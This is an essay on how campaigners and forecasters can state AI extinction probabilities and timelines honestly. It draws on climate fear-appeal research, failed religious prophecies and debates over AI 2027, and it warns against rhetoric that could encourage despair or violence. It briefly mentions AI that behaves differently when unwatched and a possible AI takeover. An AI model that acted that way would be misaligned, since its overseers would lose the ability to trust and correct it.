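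Staff at campaigning and policy organizations ran the study, which measured which messages people preferred, not what they did afterwards. The results fit a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). In that poll, 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Coxon's later post suggests that people will pay attention to talk of extinction in the right circumstances, but it gives less evidence about whether they will keep caring or do anything.

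Changing the subject can cause two problems that a preference test cannot detect. It can win support for the wrong policy, since a retraining programme may help people who lose their jobs to AI but does nothing to prevent extinction. It may also mislead people. A campaigner who worries about both jobs and extinction can honestly give a speech about jobs, but if extinction worries them more and they say "jobs" when someone asks what worries them most, they are deceiving that person.

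Nearer harms are not obviously a safer subject either. The person who shot at a councillor's house in Indianapolis left a note about data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues describe AI as one of several grievances among people who feel that the system isn't working for them, and see this as an opportunity for campaigners. It may well be one, but people who are angry about losing a job can also turn to violence.

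### Lessons from climate messages

People who advise against frightening messages often cite research on climate change. *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) argued that dire warnings threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the science. In its experiments, people with a strong belief in a just world became more sceptical about climate change after a dire message that offered no solution, and less sceptical after one that did.

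The experiments were small. The first had 97 students, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*, and the second had 45 people recruited online, according to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*. Ten years later, the same two researchers and others proposed replications with 6,860 participants in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021). They described the original studies as underpowered, meaning too small to give a reliable answer, so the original finding should carry little weight.

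Larger studies suggest that the wording of a short message matters less than either side supposes. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known approaches on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that telling people how much scientists agree corrected many misperceptions, but adding that scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference. If AI is similar, speakers gain little by making an estimate sound more frightening.

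### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured support for violence. Hoes and Gilardi recorded 19 outcomes, including whether people would sign a petition. Kestin and Soares asked about probability, confidence and priorities. The climate researchers measured beliefs, attitudes and donations. So there is no experimental support for Abrams's claim that apocalyptic language makes violence likelier, or for the opposite claim that candour is harmless.

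Researchers could test at least part of this. Suppose 3% of people who read a neutral text say they are willing to use violence for a political cause, and an extinction warning raises that to 4%. An experiment would need about 10,600 people, split evenly into two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hoes and Gilardi recruited roughly that many in total. The experiment would measure what people say they would do rather than what they actually do, but it could compare a bare probability with a carefully explained one.

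Until someone runs that experiment, the main reason to state an estimate carefully is accuracy, since a bare number misinforms people whether or not it makes anyone violent.

### How to state an estimate

Suppose a speaker says, "There's a 20% chance that AI will kill us all," on the basis of three beliefs. They think there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2050. If that happens, they think there is a 40% chance that humans permanently lose control of it soon afterwards, and if humans do lose control, a 50% chance that everyone dies. These invented figures illustrate how many different numbers one set of beliefs can produce.

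| What the number refers to | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 12% |
| Everyone dies, if someone builds superintelligence | 0.4 × 0.5 | 20% |
| Humans permanently lose control | 0.6 × 0.4 | 24% |
| Humans permanently lose control, if someone builds superintelligence | 0.4 | 40% |

Any of these could appear in a headline as the speaker's p(doom). Defining the outcome rules out half of them. "Everyone dies" is clear, unlike "doom", "catastrophe" or "things go badly". The speaker should also give a time period, since a chance of extinction means little without one.

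**Stating the conditions** of an estimate helps listeners distinguish it from the overall risk. The speaker put the chance of extinction at 20% if someone builds superintelligence, and at 12% overall. Leaving out the "if" made the danger sound two-thirds larger than the speaker believes it is. It also made it sound as if no one could affect whether extinction happens. Kestin and Soares told their audience to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and a speaker who assumes the same should say so.

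The speaker should then **give a range and explain where it comes from**. If each of the three beliefs could reasonably be lower (40%, 20% and 25%), the product is 2%. If each could be higher (80%, 60% and 75%), it is 36%. The speaker is unlikely to be wrong in the same direction every time, unless one mistake affects all three guesses, so 5% to 30% is a fair summary. This method shows listeners which belief to dispute, but splitting a claim into many steps tends to make the product too small, because people hesitate to put any step close to 100%. The calculation also leaves out other routes to extinction, such as someone using AI to make a biological weapon.

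Any precision beyond this is false precision. The essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* gives a figure about five times the 3.38% its author had published about a year earlier. Two decimal places are not meaningful in an estimate that can change that much in a year.

**Reporting disagreement** requires more detail than saying that experts are divided. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about a tenth of those he contacted. Of these, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The exact percentages aren't reliable because the response rate was so low, but a speaker could fairly say that most AI researchers think the danger deserves attention and that many think people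 exaggerate it.

It also helps to say what the disagreement is about. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. On extinction, optimists and pessimists mostly differed over forecasts and over what causes what. Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a prominent sceptic, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about things like how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Podcast guests are not a sample of experts, but the finding is worth passing on to an anxious audience, because people who think sceptics don't care whether everyone dies will find it easier to hate them.

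Finally, the speaker should **say what would change the estimate**, and choose things that other people could observe, so that listeners don't have to take the speaker's word for it. The 17.42% essay did this part well by explaining why the number had risen.

With all of this in place, the original sentence might become:

> I think there's about a 12% chance that AI kills everyone by around 2050, if companies keep competing as they do now and governments don't step in. This is a judgement, and I could defend anything from 5% to 30%. I think it's a bit more likely than not that someone builds AI far more capable than we are. If they do, I'd say there's a 40% chance that we permanently lose control of it, and then a 50% chance that nobody survives. Many researchers think I'm too pessimistic. In a large 2023 survey, the median answer was 5%, and that included futures where people survive but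 lose control. My estimate would be much lower if we had a reliable way to tell whether an AI behaves the same when nobody is watching. It would be higher if companies started relying on AI to check whether other AI is safe.

This takes about a minute to say. It will still frighten people, and a speaker who believes there is a 12% chance that everyone dies can't honestly avoid that. The statement also needs to cover what listeners can do.

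Many speakers will have less than a minute, and people will share whichever sentence contains the number. The condition behind the estimate and the doubt about it therefore belong in that same sentence: "If companies build superintelligence with today's methods, I'd guess there is a one-in-five chance that it kills everyone, though many researchers say the chance is far lower." An editor could still quote only "one in five", but would have to cut the sentence partway through.

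## Giving timelines

When a speaker warns that AI may cause extinction, the date they give can do harm separately from the probability. Waiting for a law to pass seems reasonable if AI may kill everyone in thirty years, but if it may happen next year, waiting can look like complicity, and saving money, studying or having children can seem pointless.

The evidence for these effects is uneven. The survey of end-of-world beliefs linked a near end to support for drastic measures, but it didn't cover willingness to hurt anyone. Richard Landes, a historian at Boston University, thinks that whether a movement turns to coercion is partly "a matter of patience". His example is the American sixties, which in his view began peacefully and ended with the Weathermen, a group that planted bombs. But the people he describes lost patience because their hopes had stalled, and they didn't have a date in mind.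 Neither source shows that expecting the end by a near date leads people to attack, though that is a reasonable inference.

More direct evidence that near dates affect people's plans comes only from single cases. Leaders of the Jehovah's Witnesses discouraged university partly because they thought little time was left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, wrote in February 2024 that he expected to need "the money" within about three years, by which time he thought there was a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The remark appears in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by his forecasting group, AI Futures Project. Such cases show that a near date can change what someone does with their life, but they don't show how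 often this happens.

### When the date passes

William Miller, a farmer and lay preacher from upstate New York, calculated from the Book of Daniel that Jesus would return in 1843 or 1844. In a PBS roundtable with Landes, the historian Paul Boyer says Miller's followers spread this message with charts and with newspapers printed on the new high-speed presses. Miller was reluctant to name a day. A follower, Samuel Snow, settled on 22 October 1844, and Miller accepted that date only about two weeks before it arrived.

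According to We Are the Mutants' *There Is No Advantage to Thinking* (2018), the Millerite movement had seemed to grow stronger each time a date failed, but believers had united behind this date more completely, and its failure broke them. Most drifted away. Mobs attacked some Millerite churches, but the Millerites did not turn violent. A small group decided that the date had been right, but that Christ had begun a new task in heaven that day instead of returning to earth. This group grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has more than 20 million members.

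In 1954 the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, joined a small group of believers to see how they would respond if a prophecy failed. The group had formed around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who said that aliens sent her messages. She predicted a great flood on 21 December and a rescue by flying saucer beforehand. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reported that the group mostly avoided publicity until the saucers failed to come. Early that morning Martin said she had received a message that the group had spread so much light that the flood was cancelled, and members began calling newspapers. The book became the classic evidence that committed believers respond to a failed prophecy by believing more strongly and recruiting more.

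Recently opened archives undermine that account. In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) shows from the researchers' own notes that the group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor and Martin's most important follower, had sent announcements to editors, and Martin had been preaching to high school students. The researchers also influenced the group. Members revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers didn't come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, and Laughead followed him and made a passionate speech about faith. Riecken then came back and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message that the book treats as the group's spontaneous response only after that. The group scattered within weeks.

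Kelly also says that Martin recanted, but his evidence for this is weaker. Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". These remarks could be a retreat, but they could equally be the kind of reinterpretation that Festinger's theory predicts. Both went on believing in messages from aliens, though Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy in 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings.

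The sociologist Lorne Dawson reviewed the wider research in 1999 and found that groups mainly respond to a failed prophecy by recruiting, explaining the failure away, or reaffirming their life together through ritual and mutual support. They usually say that the event took place on a spiritual plane, that God was testing the faithful, that someone miscalculated, or that someone else was to blame. Dawson thought Festinger had overstated the role of recruiting but was right that many groups survive. He also thought that survival depends on things like quick, decisive leadership, support among members, and how vague the prophecy was.

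Kelly disputes the survival claim in a companion article, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023). Scholars mostly study groups that still exist, so they miss the ones that collapsed. Dawson's review counted Martin's group as a survivor, along with a Canadian group that, according to his own source, no longer existed. Later studies mostly support Kelly on recruiting too. Two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that they recruited less successfully after their predicted dates proved wrong, and a Baha'i group that had predicted a catastrophe lost members and enthusiasm.

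Dawson and Kelly disagree about whether groups last, but not about whether they turn violent. Chen Tao, the Taiwanese group that waited for God in Texas in March 1998, fits both accounts. Many members went home, and the rest followed their leader to New York State, where he made new predictions. The group faded away without hurting anyone. Landes gives a more hopeful medieval example. When the year 1000 passed without the Last Judgment, believers in France moved the date to 1033, and a second wave of mass assemblies for peace followed.

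A failed date can still be dangerous. Aum Shinrikyo's leader staked his credibility on a catastrophe, and his followers then tried to cause one. But groups seem to disperse or reinterpret the prophecy much more often, and the harm usually falls on the believers. Laughead lost his job at a university clinic for promoting the prophecy, and a court took custody of his youngest daughter after relatives questioned his sanity.

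### How a forecast becomes a deadline

AI forecasters rarely name a day, but people can come to treat a forecast as a deadline as it spreads. In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues told a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent. They wrote two endings and called the story "one of many possible futures". In *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked whether the team really thought things would move this fast, and answered, "Sort of no". He suggested reading it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five of the futures he considered possible would be slower.

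*AI 2027* used its authors' mode, the single year they thought AGI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not, were later. The mode is earlier because AGI can't arrive much sooner than next year but could easily take decades longer than expected. A commenter in the online discussion *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?* gave another reason such a story runs fast. The authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next. If every step takes its most likely time, the story leaves out the long delay that usually affects at least one step.

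Press coverage left out most of this. When AI Futures Project published a new model around the end of 2025, *Inc.* ran a headline about an expert who had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027" and was now changing his timeline. The *Daily Mirror* promised to reveal "exactly how long is left". AI Futures Project replied that it had never been confident about 2027, and that reporters had compared its old mode with its new median or with the output of its new model. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years. The group admitted that it hadn't displayed the right numbers prominently, and putting a year in the title probably added to the confusion.

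The table gives the median dates for AGI that the project published for Kokotajlo and for his co-author Eli Lifland.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| **2021** | 2029 | 2060 |
| **January 2024** | 2027 | 2038 |
| **April 2025** (*AI 2027* published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| **November 2025** | 2030 | 2035 |
| **January 2026** | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The forecasts have since moved back toward earlier dates. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and they later revised this to about 75%.

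Then in November METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) worked out that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that happening by November had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would choose over the best human research team, will probably arrive in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance of AGI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

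The full title of that update includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Someone who reads only the title learns the year but not the probability or the assumption about slowing down. The authors had complained about much the same problem in January.

Others read the same evidence differently. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. He also reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months at the present pace. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) doubts that AI is speeding up researchers as much as some readings of METR's report assume. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic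 would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and their answers imply a speed-up of only about 1.3 times.

Forecasters who keep changing the date can look like failed prophets, and from outside it can be hard to tell an honest revision from an excuse. But these forecasters published probabilities in advance, gave reasons for each change, and moved the date in both directions. A prophet rescuing a failed prediction has no reason to move the date closer, unless, like Aum's leader, he needs a catastrophe. The revisions do show that people shouldn't organize their lives around any one of these dates. Someone who relied on the median Lifland gave in January 2026 would have expected nine years to prepare, but ten months later his group was telling people to get ready for 2027.

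### What "we have until 2035" gets wrong

Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that someone builds superintelligence by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2035 and 80% by the end of 2050. A journalist or a worried friend who shortens this to "we have until 2035" makes three mistakes.

It implies that people are safe until 2035, although the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence will arrive before then, and a 10% chance that it will arrive in roughly the next two years. It also makes 2035 sound like the end, although the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody will have built superintelligence by then, and a 20% chance that it will arrive after 2050 or never. And it is about everyone dying, whereas the forecast is about when a technology will arrive. The forecaster may think that superintelligence would probably not kill anyone, or that the last chance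 to prevent disaster will come years before it arrives.

An accurate version is only a little longer: "I think there's about a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2035, a 10% chance that it happens by 2028, and a 20% chance that we still won't have it in 2050."

A forecaster can use the same numbers to update the forecast as years pass without superintelligence. The forecaster rules out the years that have passed and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they again add up to 100%. If superintelligence has not arrived by the end of 2035, 50 percentage points remain, and 30 of these fall between 2036 and 2050. The chance of superintelligence by 2050 is then 30 ÷ 50, or 60%, down from 80%.

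| Period | Forecast now | If 2028 passes quietly | If 2035 passes quietly |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By the end of 2028** | 10% | – | – |
| **2029–2035** | 40% | 44% | – |
| **2036–2050** | 30% | 33% | 60% |
| **After 2050 or never** | 20% | 22% | 40% |
| **Median date** | End of 2035 | Mid-2038 | Mid-2048 |

The last row assumes the probability is spread evenly within each period. After a quiet 2035, the median jumps by more than twelve years, although the forecaster has broken no promise and made no mistake. AI Futures Project expected something similar when a reader asked about its own forecasts. If AI seems to be taking longer, the group might become less certain of the date, because the uncertainty spreads over more years.

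This calculation uses only the fact that superintelligence has not arrived. By 2035 people will know a lot more. The forecaster should lower the 60% considerably if AI has barely improved for five years, and raise it if AI is already doing most AI research.

Listeners also have to decide how much to trust the forecaster. Suppose a listener is undecided between this forecast and a sceptic's, which gives only a 10% chance by 2035. If 2035 passes quietly, the listener's confidence in the first forecast should fall from 50% to about 36%, a real loss of credibility but not a refutation. If the first forecaster had said 99%, it should fall to about 1%. Dorothy Martin expressed no doubt about 21 December, so her prediction was refuted when that morning passed quietly.

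It helps to publish a forecast together with how it will change if the predicted event hasn't happened by a certain date. If a forecaster says in 2026, "If we get to 2036 without it, I'll say 60% by 2050," it will be harder to accuse them of inventing an excuse in 2036. Listeners also learn in advance that a year without the event would be good news but wouldn't mean the danger was over.

### Dates, stages and closing chances

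A speaker can sometimes describe a **stage of capability** instead of giving a date: "The danger goes up sharply once AI can do AI research without people." This stays useful if progress speeds up or slows down, and it shows disagreements about particular steps that a single date for "superintelligence" would hide. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress will then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. He thinks METR's findings are strong evidence on the first question and moderate evidence on the second. Tadepalli thinks they are no evidence on the second, because AI might still lack data from fields outside AI research.

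One problem with stages is that the public may not know when a company has reached one. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it could take longer to judge such a prediction if the most powerful systems stay inside the company. It also raises the question of what probability Anthropic meant, since "we expect" sounds like more than 50% but some of the company's other statements gave a different impression. A listener who hears only about stages will reasonably ask when to expect them, so the speaker needs an answer ready.

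That answer should usually be a range with probabilities. A lone median is easy to mistake for a deadline. A range without probabilities, such as "five to twenty-five years", leaves unclear how likely either end is and whether the event could fall outside it. If there is only time for one number, the chance of the event within a period that matters to the audience is better than a median. A legislator with a four-year term can do more with "about a one-in-five chance before the end of 2030", which follows from the forecast above, than with "2035".

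The speaker should also say what the date refers to. Mowshowitz lists six things people may mean by a timeline, from the arrival of a system with some particular ability to the moment when everyone is "actually and physically dead". One is the point of no return, after which human decisions can't change the outcome. That point may come long before any visible disaster, and it is probably the most useful date for policymakers to estimate.

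A warning that **the chance to act is closing** is also the riskiest to announce. It gives people a reason to do something now, but it also implies that ordinary politics will soon be useless, and a person who believes that has lost one of the main reasons for rejecting violence. This too is inference, since no study shows that such wording leads to attacks. Still, the speaker can easily reduce the risk by naming a specific opportunity and what comes after it. "Parliament votes on this bill in March, and if it fails we'll bring it back" is urgent without making March the last chance. Someone who really believes that there will be no further chances shouldn't pretend otherwise, but they should be very sure before saying so, because many earlier claims of a last chance were wrong.

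### Urgency without a deadline

Campaigners may object that this much caution about dates removes the urgency policymakers need, because governments put off problems that have no date. The Year 2000 bug had a fixed deadline, and engineers met it. Policymakers could take an estimate such as "perhaps 2028, perhaps after 2050" as a reason to wait.

They may be right about how politicians behave, but superintelligence has no real deadline that everyone can look up, as the Year 2000 bug did. If campaigners invent one and it passes, opponents will quote it for years. A false deadline can also lead to bad policy before it passes, because governments will drop any measure that can't be finished in time, such as a treaty or better methods for inspecting AI systems.

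An uncertain forecast can still show how delay increases the risk. Suppose a treaty takes five years to negotiate and put into effect. On the forecast above, if governments start at the end of 2026, there is about a 27% chance that superintelligence arrives before the treaty is working. If they start three years later, the chance is about 44%. Each year of delay adds nearly six percentage points. This is a strong argument for starting now, and it doesn't depend on anything happening in a particular year.

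Some forecasters think superintelligence is about as likely as not within the next year or so, and they should say that. But Mowshowitz, who thinks the danger is close, argues that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than we may have, or if it assumes everything happens in 2027 and has no fallback. A policymaker who accepts this would push for emergency powers to halt a dangerous training run, since those powers might be needed within months, and would also fund inspectors who won't be qualified until 2030.

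## Telling people what they can do

People who have just heard that AI may kill everyone usually want to know what they can do about it. Many warnings, including Coxon's resignation post, don't include this, so anyone who takes them seriously has to work out a response alone.

### Fear and efficacy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, a theory of when fear leads to useful action. In her account, people who hear a warning first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore the rest of the warning. If it frightens them, they go on to judge whether the recommended action works (response efficacy) and whether they are able to take it (self-efficacy).

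Frightened people will try to control the danger, for instance by getting vaccinated, if they see something effective they can do. Otherwise, they will try to control their fear. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists some of the ways they do this: avoiding the subject, rejecting the message, and playing down the threat. A person who can neither act nor stop believing the message could also easily fall into despair, though the paper doesn't list it.

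Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, tested this theory and several others by pooling 127 articles, which covered 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour toward the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect, meaning that the average person who saw a frightening message ended up closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

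| Type of message | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| With a statement about efficacy | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Recommending a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 |
| Recommending a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 |
| High fear compared with moderate fear | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |

Witte was right that efficacy matters, since messages that mentioned it had about twice the effect. But messages that didn't mention it still worked, and the team found no circumstances in which fear made things worse. This contradicts the stronger version of the theory, in which fear without efficacy backfires. Very frightening messages also seem to work no better than moderately frightening ones, though that finding rests on only 21 samples.

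Individual results vary a lot around these averages. In one of the larger experiments, by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect without an efficacy statement (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). In a smaller experiment, by Wurtele and Maddux, the message with no efficacy statement did best.

The finding that nothing backfired also doesn't cover warnings that come without a recommendation, which matter most here. Tannenbaum and colleagues define a fear appeal as a message about the harm that will follow if people ignore its recommendations, which includes "Smoking kills, so quit" but not "AI will kill us all." Most of the studies were also about health, where one person can usually reduce their own risk, but nobody can do that with extinction.

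There is less evidence about what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study counted vaccinations, and it found that fear made no difference to them. Researchers still disagree about fear appeals, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites opponents who think they work only in very rare cases.

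### A doom message in 63 countries

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because nobody can fix it alone. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was an illustrated "doom and gloom" text, in which readers who worried about polar bears and rising seas read that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible". A control group read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

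The doom text increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. They agreed to share a tip about eating less meat and dairy, not the doom text.

The team then offered to pay for a tree for each page of a tedious task that participants finished, up to eight pages. Each page had 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. People who had read the doom text planted fewer trees than the control group. The text also reduced support for climate policies among people who weren't already convinced about climate change.

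The doom message may have reduced tree planting by making people feel helpless, an explanation that Vlasceanu and colleagues mention. But some quite hopeful interventions reduced it too. One asked people to write to a child of the future about their own efforts for the planet, and another invited them to join others in cutting emissions. The interventions that reduced planting also took the longest, and the tree-planting task came last, so some people may have run out of patience. Some of the reductions remained after the team adjusted for time. I would be wary of citing this study as proof that doom paralyses people, but it does show that a message can do very well on social media without getting anyone to do more.

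One of the eleven interventions was much like an efficacy message in that it described successful collective efforts, such as repairing the ozone layer. It increased support for climate policy among people who already took the problem fairly seriously, but they planted no more trees than the control group.

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, found a similar gap with 7,624 American adults. People who were told how much various actions would cut emissions rated the actions as more effective but were no more inclined to take them. The exercise that raised intentions most asked people to imagine themselves living in a future ruined by a failure to act, but it didn't change how effective they thought the actions were. So believing that an action works may be neither necessary nor sufficient for intending to take it, which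 fits poorly with Witte's theory.

That exercise also made people angrier. This hardly matters when the action is driving less, but it is a concern for AI campaigners who want to use the exercise. In the research on radicalization, anger was among the stronger correlates of willingness to use violence, and warnings about AI often name a few companies at which people could direct their anger. Another exercise, in which people chose one action and planned the steps and likely obstacles, also increased intentions to act and seems safer to copy.

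### Who can change the outcome

Any warning about AI implies something about who can affect what happens, even if the speaker doesn't mention it. A listener may draw one of three conclusions.

| Kind of agency | What the listener concludes | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | Nobody can change the outcome | Withdrawal or quietism |
| **Shared** | Many people can each change it a little, by lawful means | Voting, research, protest, ordinary work |
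| **Heroic** | One person must save everyone | Exhaustion, and perhaps a belief that normal rules no longer apply |

Speakers often imply, without meaning to, that people can do nothing. "The companies will never stop" sounds like criticism of the companies, but listeners can also take it to mean that there is no point in trying. AI's promoters do this too. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable can create a sense of desperation.

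Optimism can also lead people to stop working on AI safety. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes how the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thought current methods would be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative research. He may be right, but a speaker who wants people to keep working has to persuade them that the problem is unsolved but solvable.

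Shared agency is the most accurate of the three for nearly everyone. It includes ordinary work, since a nurse who votes, writes one letter and goes back to nursing has done something reasonable. Its main weakness is that it can be slow, which is little comfort to someone who expects superintelligence next year. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI in Britain, takes hope from the campaign against slavery, which changed the public's mind quickly. But its founders formed their committee in 1787, Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, and full abolition took about three more decades.

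### When one person must save everyone

Suppose 10,000 people write to their representatives about an AI safety bill, and their letters raise its chance of passing from 30% to 35%. Suppose also that the law would reduce the chance of extinction from 10% to 9%. The letters then reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 2,000, and each writer's share of that is 1 in 20 million. With about 8 billion people alive, each letter saves 400 lives on average. So even though a single letter will almost certainly change nothing, writing one can be well worth half an hour.

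The same arithmetic is dangerous when used by someone who thinks everything depends on them. If they think a crime has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, they can calculate that it would save 8,000 people on average, and may decide it is justified. The calculation leaves out that the crime could also make extinction more likely, for instance by discrediting everyone trying to prevent it. If that adds a two-in-a-million chance of extinction, the crime would on average cause 8,000 more deaths than it prevents. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well enough to know which is larger. The letter writer's numbers are guesses too, but if they are wrong, only the half hour spent on the letter is lost.

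People who share a task can rest and ask someone else whether a plan is sensible. A person who believes nobody else will act has less reason to do either, and may see objections as obstacles.

The evidence that heroic agency is dangerous is thin. The survey of end-of-world beliefs linked a sense of personal control to support for extreme action, but feeling some control over the outcome is different from feeling solely responsible for it. The finding on obsessive passion is more relevant, but obsessive passion isn't a measure of heroism either.

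A sense of heroic duty is, however, a poor sign that someone is dangerous. Yudkowsky's long Harry Potter fan fiction popularized the idea of "heroic responsibility", in which a person must see that a job gets done whatever anyone else does. Many people in AI safety admire the story, but prosecutors have accused only a handful of people from that community of violence. The same attitude can lead to lawful sacrifices. Transformer interviewed Michael Trazzi, who spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Speakers should avoid encouraging heroic responsibility mainly because the idea is false for almost every listener and probably wears people out.

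It is also unclear whether offering people lawful actions prevents violence. It should help if people turn to violence because they see no legitimate alternative, but the pooled radicalization studies give that idea little support. I think the stronger argument is that some of these actions may reduce the risk from AI, and that people with something useful to do are less likely to give up.

### Two kinds of advice for people who expect the worst

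On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The announcement was a joke, but most of the post was serious. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* summarizes the post in three claims: that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plausible plan for alignment, that the right thing to do is to maximize the log odds of survival, and that the way to do so is to think of it as dying with dignity.

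The odds of survival are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, and the log odds are the logarithm of that. On this scale, every doubling of the odds counts the same. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% therefore earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second saves more than 160 times as many people on average. The scale makes no difference to someone choosing what to do today, because whatever raises the log odds most also raises the probability most. But it does change how the effort feels, because a person who expects to lose can still see that they are making progress.

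Yudkowsky was trying to prevent two mistakes. The first is giving up. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* says that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a tech salary on short-term pleasures. The second is assuming that some unlikely plan will work and then breaking ordinary moral rules for its sake. Yudkowsky told readers not to do this, however desperate things looked.

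Yudkowsky's phrase about dying with dignity may have undone some of this. Ladish found it "demotivating and depressing", and to many people dying with dignity means accepting death, so the phrase risks encouraging them to give up. Ladish prefers an idea from the card game Magic, in which a losing player looks for the few draws that could still win (the "outs") and plays for those. This is more cheerful, but it risks encouraging heroics. A card player knows what is in the deck, whereas someone frightened about AI doesn't know all the ways that things could go well, and may mistake one desperate plan for the only out.

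One reader of Yudkowsky's post wrote that it had finally convinced them to try to solve alignment, while another expected it to cause some people psychological harm. MIRI kept working, and in 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research. Some researchers have become far less pessimistic than Yudkowsky was. Transformer reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%.

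A 2021 blog post took its advice from the early church. Many of the first Christians expected Jesus to return within their lifetimes, and some sold their property or stopped working. The blogger drew three lessons from what church leaders told them: tell the truth boldly, follow common-sense morality, and don't quit your day job. Paul had to tell the Thessalonians to go back to work, and he sometimes made tents for a living while he preached. The blogger thought the modern version of this advice would probably include having a pension.

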